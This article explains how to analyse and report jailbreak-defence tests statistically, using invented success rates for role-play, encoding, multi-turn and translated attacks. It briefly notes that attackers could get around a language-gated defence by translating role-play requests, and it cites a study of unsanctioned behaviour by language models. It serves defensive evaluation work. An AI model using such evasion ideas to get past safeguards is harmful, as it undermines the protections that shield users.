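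Some changes in how a tester counts successes can alter the order of the rates, even though they may look like changes of scale. Moving the threshold for a harmful answer can do this. The random-deletion defence, for example, raised the ASR under a strict threshold and lowered it under a loose one. Allowing more tries per request can also change the order. Suppose that, without a defence, half the requests in a family succeed on 60% of tries and the other half never do, and that with the defence every request succeeds on 25% of tries. With one try per request, the defence lowers the ASR from 30% to 25%. With ten independent tries, it raises the share of requests that succeed at least once from 50% to 94%.

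## A worked analysis and a way to report it

The data in this example are invented. A developer tests a safety prompt against four attack families: role-play, encoding, persuasion spread over several turns (multi-turn), and requests translated into another language. Before the test, the developer writes down the four families and gives each a quarter of the attack mix. Each family gets 200 attack prompts with the defence off and 200 different ones with it on, so the test produces 1,600 responses. Every attack prompt makes a different harmful request, which lets the developer treat the responses as independent.

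With success rates near 30%, a simple effect has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The design therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 13 points in any one family.

| Attack family | Successes, defence off | Successes, defence on | Simple effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 90 of 200 (45%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | −25 | 4.5 | −33.8 to −16.2 |
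| Encoding | 60 of 200 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | −15 | 4.1 | −23.1 to −6.9 |
| Multi-turn | 40 of 200 (20%) | 64 of 200 (32%) | +12 | 4.3 | +3.5 to +20.5 |
| Translated | 30 of 200 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | +10 | 4.0 | +2.2 to +17.8 |

For role-play, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200), or 4.5 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the effect.

### From a good average to a reversal

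The average effect is (−25 − 15 + 12 + 10)/4 = −4.5 points. Its standard error is 2.1 points (the square root of the sum of the four variances, divided by four). The average is therefore 2.1 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03). A developer who stopped here could announce that the defence had cut the ASR from 27.5% to 23.0%, a statistically significant improvement.

Cochran's Q uses the precision-weighted average effect, which is −3.8 points. The four families contribute 22.1, 7.5, 13.2 and 12.0 to Q, for a total of 54.8 on three degrees of freedom. This exceeds the 5% critical value of 7.81, so the effects clearly differ between families.

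The effects also differ in sign. The Gail–Simon sums are 30.7 + 13.3 = 44.0 for the two helped families and 7.6 + 6.3 = 14.0 (summed before rounding) for the two hurt ones. The smaller sum is well above the critical value of 5.43, and the formula in the SAS manual gives p = 0.0008. Held's *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon* provides an R function that needs only the effects and their standard errors.

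SAS also offers a one-sided version, which tests whether the defence hurts any family. Here it gives p = 0.002. This version may be more useful to a developer who is already sure the defence helps somewhere and is concerned about harm.

Holm's method then shows which families changed. The p-values are below 0.0001 for role-play (threshold 0.0125), 0.0003 for encoding (threshold 0.0167), 0.006 for multi-turn (threshold 0.025) and 0.012 for translated requests (threshold 0.05). Each is below its threshold, so all four effects are statistically significant, including both harms.

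The average also depends on the mix. Let h be the share of attacks from the two hurt families, with equal shares within each pair. The helped pair has an average effect of −20 points and the hurt pair +11, so:

average effect = −20(1 − h) + 11h = 31h − 20

The defence does more harm than good once h exceeds 20/31, or about 65%. Sampling noise gives that threshold a 95% interval of about 51% to 80%. Raising h from 50% to 52% would make the average statistically insignificant (p = 0.07).

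### Checks on the result

These results depend heavily on the prompts being independent. Suppose each cell had instead contained 20 requests, each in ten templates, with the correlation of 0.62 that Alotaibi and Ahmed found between repeat attacks on the same request. The 200 prompts would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones, and every variance would be 6.6 times as large. The table of percentages would be unchanged, but Q would fall to 8.3, just above its critical value. The Gail–Simon statistic would fall to 2.1 (p = 0.25), and the average would be only 0.8 standard errors from zero.

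The measured harms could also come from errors by the judge. If the defence did nothing to translated requests but raised the judge's false-alarm rate from zero to 12%, the measured ASR would rise from 15% to 25%. For multi-turn attacks, a false-alarm rate of 15% would explain the measured increase. The developer should therefore have people read a sample of the supposed successes from both of these attack families, with the defence on and off, without telling them which setting produced each response.

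Switching from percentage points to log-odds changes the average more than it changes the reversal. In log-odds, the four effects are −1.19, −0.89, +0.63 and +0.64, and the Gail–Simon statistic is still about 13.5. The equal-weight average is −0.20 (standard error 0.12), which is no longer significant (p = 0.10). The apparent success therefore depends on measuring the effects in percentage points, although that is a reasonable scale for someone counting successful attacks.

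### Three readings of the same table

A supporter of the average would switch the defence on. If attacks from the four families are equally common and do equal damage when they succeed, the defence prevents 45 successes per 1,000 attacks. The table alone doesn't show whether those conditions hold. The same method should lead a developer who expects mostly translated requests to leave the defence off.

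Someone concerned with the worst attack family would also switch the defence on. The highest ASR in any tested family falls from 45% (role-play) to 32% (multi-turn). This 13-point improvement has a standard error of 4.8 points, and the upward bias from taking a measured maximum is only about 0.1 points here because one family is well ahead in each arm. If a fraction f of attackers move to the family with the highest ASR and the rest keep the original mix, the expected ASR changes by −13f − 4.5(1 − f) points, which is a reduction for any f. If the two families where the defence raises ASR made up 80% of the original mix, the defence would raise the average ASR for that mix by 4.8 points, but it would still lower the expected ASR if more than about 27% of attackers switched.

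Someone who tests interactions first would not summarise the result as a 4.5-point improvement. That alone doesn't settle whether to use the defence, but the simple effects suggest a better option than using it everywhere or nowhere. Turning the defence off for translated requests alone would change the average to (−25 − 15 + 12 + 0)/4 = −7 points. Turning it off for multi-turn attacks as well would give −10 points, more than twice the original benefit.

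The first option is more realistic because software can recognise a language much more easily than gradual persuasion. However, an attacker who discovered the rule could switch the defence off by translating a role-play request, and role-play succeeds 45% of the time without the defence. The developer would need to test translated role-play before adopting the rule.

### Partial pooling

With 200 prompts per cell, the raw simple effects are precise enough to use directly. With only 20, each would have a standard error of 12 to 14 points. The developer could then use the average for every family, which hides the differences, or rely on four very noisy estimates. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates moving further.

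In the simplest version, the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. The pooled estimate for family k is:

pooled d_k = m + B_k (d_k − m), where B_k = τ² / (τ² + s_k²)

Here s_k is the standard error of the raw estimate, and B_k is the share of the family's distance from the average that remains after the adjustment. If the families barely differ, τ is small and the estimates move almost all the way to the average. If they differ a lot or the data are plentiful, B_k is close to 1 and the estimates hardly change.

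One standard method estimates τ from how far Q exceeds its expected value of K − 1. For the four families, it gives 17.6 points with 200 prompts per cell. With 20 prompts per cell and roughly the same success rates, it gives 12.1 points.

| Attack family | Raw effect | Pooled, 200 prompts per cell | Pooled, 20 prompts per cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | −25 | −23.7 | −12.9 |
| Encoding | −15 | −14.5 | −9.2 |
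| Multi-turn | +12 | +11.1 | +3.0 |
| Translated | +10 | +9.3 | +2.7 |

In the smaller test, pooling cuts both harms to about 3 points. That would be sensible if the rises were noise, but here it would make two real harms look minor. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) explains that pooling is most likely to make an estimate worse when the raw estimate is already precise or the true value is far from the centre. Replacing a raw estimate with the average reduces the expected squared error only if the true effect is within one standard error of that average. In the smaller test, encoding would meet this condition (10.5 points away, with a standard error of 13.0), but the other three families would not.

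Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, tested pooling on simulated medical trials. Every version had an overall error 8% to 43% lower than that of the raw subgroup estimates. In one simulation, a treatment did almost nothing for one of 15 overlapping subgroups and clearly helped the rest. The raw estimates correctly identified that one subgroup 70% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for models that pooled one set of subgroups at a time and about 90% for models that pooled them all together.

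Pooling also reduced the exaggeration that comes from picking the worst result. In the subgroup with the lowest estimate, the raw estimate was too low by 0.13 on average, more than a third of the effect the trial was designed to detect. The pooled estimates were off by 0.06 or less. Pooling would therefore help a tester who wants to report the most harmed family.

However, the unhelped subgroup in that simulation still had a tiny benefit, so these results don't show how well pooling finds a reversal. Wolbers and colleagues also warn that two to five groups usually contain too little information to estimate τ. The result then depends on the prior, which is the analyst's assumption about how large the spread probably is. They suggest basing the prior on the effect the trial was planned to detect, trying other priors too, and showing pooled estimates next to the raw ones. All of this advice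 applies to an analysis with four attack families.

### Mixed models and the missing term

A mixed model does the pooling and the significance testing in one fit, using the individual responses. It extends the logistic regression from earlier:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bD + c_k + e_k D + r_j

The new term, r_j, is how easily request j succeeds. The terms c_k, e_k and r_j are random effects, meaning the model treats each set as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's spread. The defence-by-family terms, e_k, let the defence's effect vary around b, and partial pooling pulls them towards zero.

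Many published models leave those terms out. A random-intercept model includes c_k and r_j but no e_k, so it allows some families to be stronger than others but assumes that the defence shifts the log-odds equally in all of them. Fitted to the four-family data, such a model would give an estimate that the defence cuts the odds of success by about 20% in every family, with no warning from the software. The odds actually fall by 69% for role-play and rise by 88% for multi-turn attacks.

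Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* illustrates this kind of model with military equipment whose performance varies from day to day. A random intercept for each day lets testers generalise beyond the few days of the trial. In a jailbreak test, an intercept for each request accounts for the clustering that reduced 200 prompts to 30, but it can't show whether a defence helps one family and hurts another.

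*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) analysed 20,812 simulated attacks to estimate how attackers' success depended on four features of the instructions they were given. It used random intercepts for risk area, prompt template and target model. An analysis with only random intercepts assumes that each feature has the same effect, in log-odds, on every target model and in every risk area.

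Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, made a similar assumption in their pooled models but also checked it. They studied how 12 features of a scenario affect unsanctioned behaviour, using 628,653 samples from 23 language models in 11 environments. They also ran a separate fit for each of the 253 pairs of language model and environment. Where a stated goal or a conflict of goals had a significant effect, it was the expected one in 92% of cases. The effect of irrelevant material was less consistent. Adding more of it increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, a difference that a single pooled effect can't represent.

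Other researchers have put such differences into the model itself. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) let the effect of a prompt's language vary with the attack strategy and the type of harm. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) let the effect of using text alone, instead of text with images, vary by model. It reports that text-only prompts were more successful "overall", with a coefficient of 2.39 in log-odds. But because the model includes interaction terms, 2.39 is the effect for the reference model, GPT-4o. The effect for any other model is the sum of 2.39 and that model's own term:

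| Model | Interaction term | Effect of text-only prompts | Odds of success multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 0 | +2.39 | 10.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | −1.23 | +1.16 | 3.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | −2.21 | +0.18 | 1.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus | −3.39 | −1.00 | 0.37 |

A tester who fits defence-by-family terms can make the same mistake. If role-play is the reference family, b is the defence's effect on role-play, not its average effect.

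#### What NIST and HiBayES cover

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a guide to mixed models for AI testing by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. They distinguish a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions the set could have contained. They applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the mixed models estimated the second kind of accuracy more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression.

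The distinction also applies to jailbreak tests, where an interval for role-play prompts in general must be wider than one for the 200 tested prompts.

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, mixed models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Language models averaged about 83% on two tasks, but on one of them they answered each question more consistently and varied more from question to question. A jailbreak tester could use the same breakdown to decide whether to add new requests or repeat existing ones. The summary's examples measure accuracy on ordinary question sets. They don't compare results with a defence on and off or include a defence-by-family term, which a tester would have to add.

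Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for mixed models in which the analyst states priors and gets a range of plausible values for each quantity. One example uses 11,650 attempts by four language models at tasks of three difficulty levels, and lets the effect of extra reasoning effort differ by model and difficulty. More effort helped o3-mini at every level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. Replacing reasoning effort with a defence, and difficulty with attack family, would give the structure that a jailbreak test needs, though none of the examples concerns a defence.

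Anyone adapting HiBayES this way should change its priors. It gives each combination of model and difficulty its own prior centred on zero, so the effects don't pull one another towards a shared average. For partial pooling across families, the tester should give the family effects a common mean and estimate their spread. Elsewhere, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its weight on a spread below about 0.2 in log-odds. The spread in the four-family example is about 0.9, so copying that prior would pull the effects together far too strongly.

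Their rule for declaring two results equivalent is also risky. It applies when the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. Suppose one family has an effect between −12 and −8 points, and a second, barely tested family has one between −30 and +20. The two would count as equivalent under this rule, although the second effect could be seriously harmful.

HiBayES's overall figure has hidden weights too. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, while HiBayES gives about 66%, midway between the two scores. Luettgau and colleagues consider this the intuitive answer, but it weights coding and reasoning equally. A tester can use HiBayES to estimate each family's effect and still calculate the average under the stated attack mix.

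### Tested families and new ones

The −4.5-point average, with its standard error of 2.1, applies only to new prompts from the four tested attack families. To generalize to a fifth family, the developer has to assume that the four are like a random sample from a larger population of families, and to count the differences between them as part of the uncertainty.

Under that assumption, the average effect across the population is still about −4.5 points, but its standard error rises to 9.0. The effect on one new family could plausibly be anywhere from about −43 to +34 points, and there is about a 40% chance that the defence would make that family more successful. These figures still understate the uncertainty, because they treat τ as known when it is estimated from only four families.

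More prompts would hardly help, because even with unlimited prompts per family the standard error would still be 17.6/√4, or 8.8 points. It would take about 120 families to show that the average across the population is below zero. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which uses 29,923 results from nine benchmarks, similarly argues that more tasks from the same benchmarks don't necessarily settle a ranking of AI agents when the agents' performance depends on the benchmark.

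Some researchers report estimates both for the tasks they tested and for a new task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models helped 153 novices with five laboratory tasks, and partially pooled the effects. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks, and by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a hypothetical new task of the same type. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect.

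The assumption of random sampling is harder to justify for attacks. Testers usually choose well-known families, and attackers invent new ones to get past the defences in use. A new family could therefore do more damage than calculated.

### An order for reporting

A report can satisfy most of the demands of all three views if it presents the results in this order.

1. **The plan.** List the attack families, the number of different requests, the judge, the number of tries and the attack mix, all fixed before the test. Give the reason for the mix, and the smallest harm that would matter. If the test has random settings, use the same ones in both arms. Bounite and Iklassov found that the ASR of one undefended agent differed by 1.6 points between two sets of six settings.
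2. **The simple effects.** Give the counts with the defence off and on for each family, then the change in percentage points with its 95% interval. This belongs before any average because, as Reš and colleagues put it, aggregate success rates "conflate defense quality with benchmark composition".
3. **The interaction.** Report Q, and the Gail–Simon result if any family looks hurt. Use Holm's method before naming the families that changed. Pooled estimates can go next to the raw ones but shouldn't replace them.
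4. **The average.** State its weights in the same sentence. If the effects differ in sign, add the mix at which the average reaches zero.
5. **The worst family.** Name it and give its ASR in both arms, since the defence may change which family is worst.

The wording should then depend on the result. The first two examples below use other invented figures, with a standard error of 4.3 points for each simple effect. If there is no sign of an interaction, the report could read:

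> The defence lowered the ASR by an average of 9.8 points across four equally weighted attack families (95% interval 5.5 to 14.0). The simple effects ranged from −8 to −12 points, with no sign of an interaction (Q = 0.5 on 3 degrees of freedom, p = 0.92). The test could easily have missed a difference of less than 17 points between two families.

If the effects differ in size:

> The measured ASR fell in all four families, but by very different amounts: 30 points for role-play, 22 for encoding, 8 for multi-turn attacks and 3 for translated requests (Q = 25 on 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). The equal-weight average fall is 15.8 points. The expected benefit is much smaller for a system that receives mostly translated requests, and the interval for those requests (−11.4 to +5.4) includes a small increase in ASR.

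If a family's measured ASR rises but the Gail–Simon test isn't significant, the report should give the rise and its interval and call a reversal possible but unproven. When the effects do differ in sign, as in the four-family example, it could read:

The defence lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 25 percentage points for role-play and 15 for encoding, but raised it by 12 for multi-turn attacks and 10 for translated requests. This reversal is statistically significant (Gail–Simon p = 0.0008). With equal weights, the average change is −4.5 points, but it becomes an increase if multi-turn attacks and translated requests make up more than about 65% of attacks. The highest ASR among the tested families fell from 45% (role-play) to 32% (multi-turn). These results don't show how the defence would affect other attack families.
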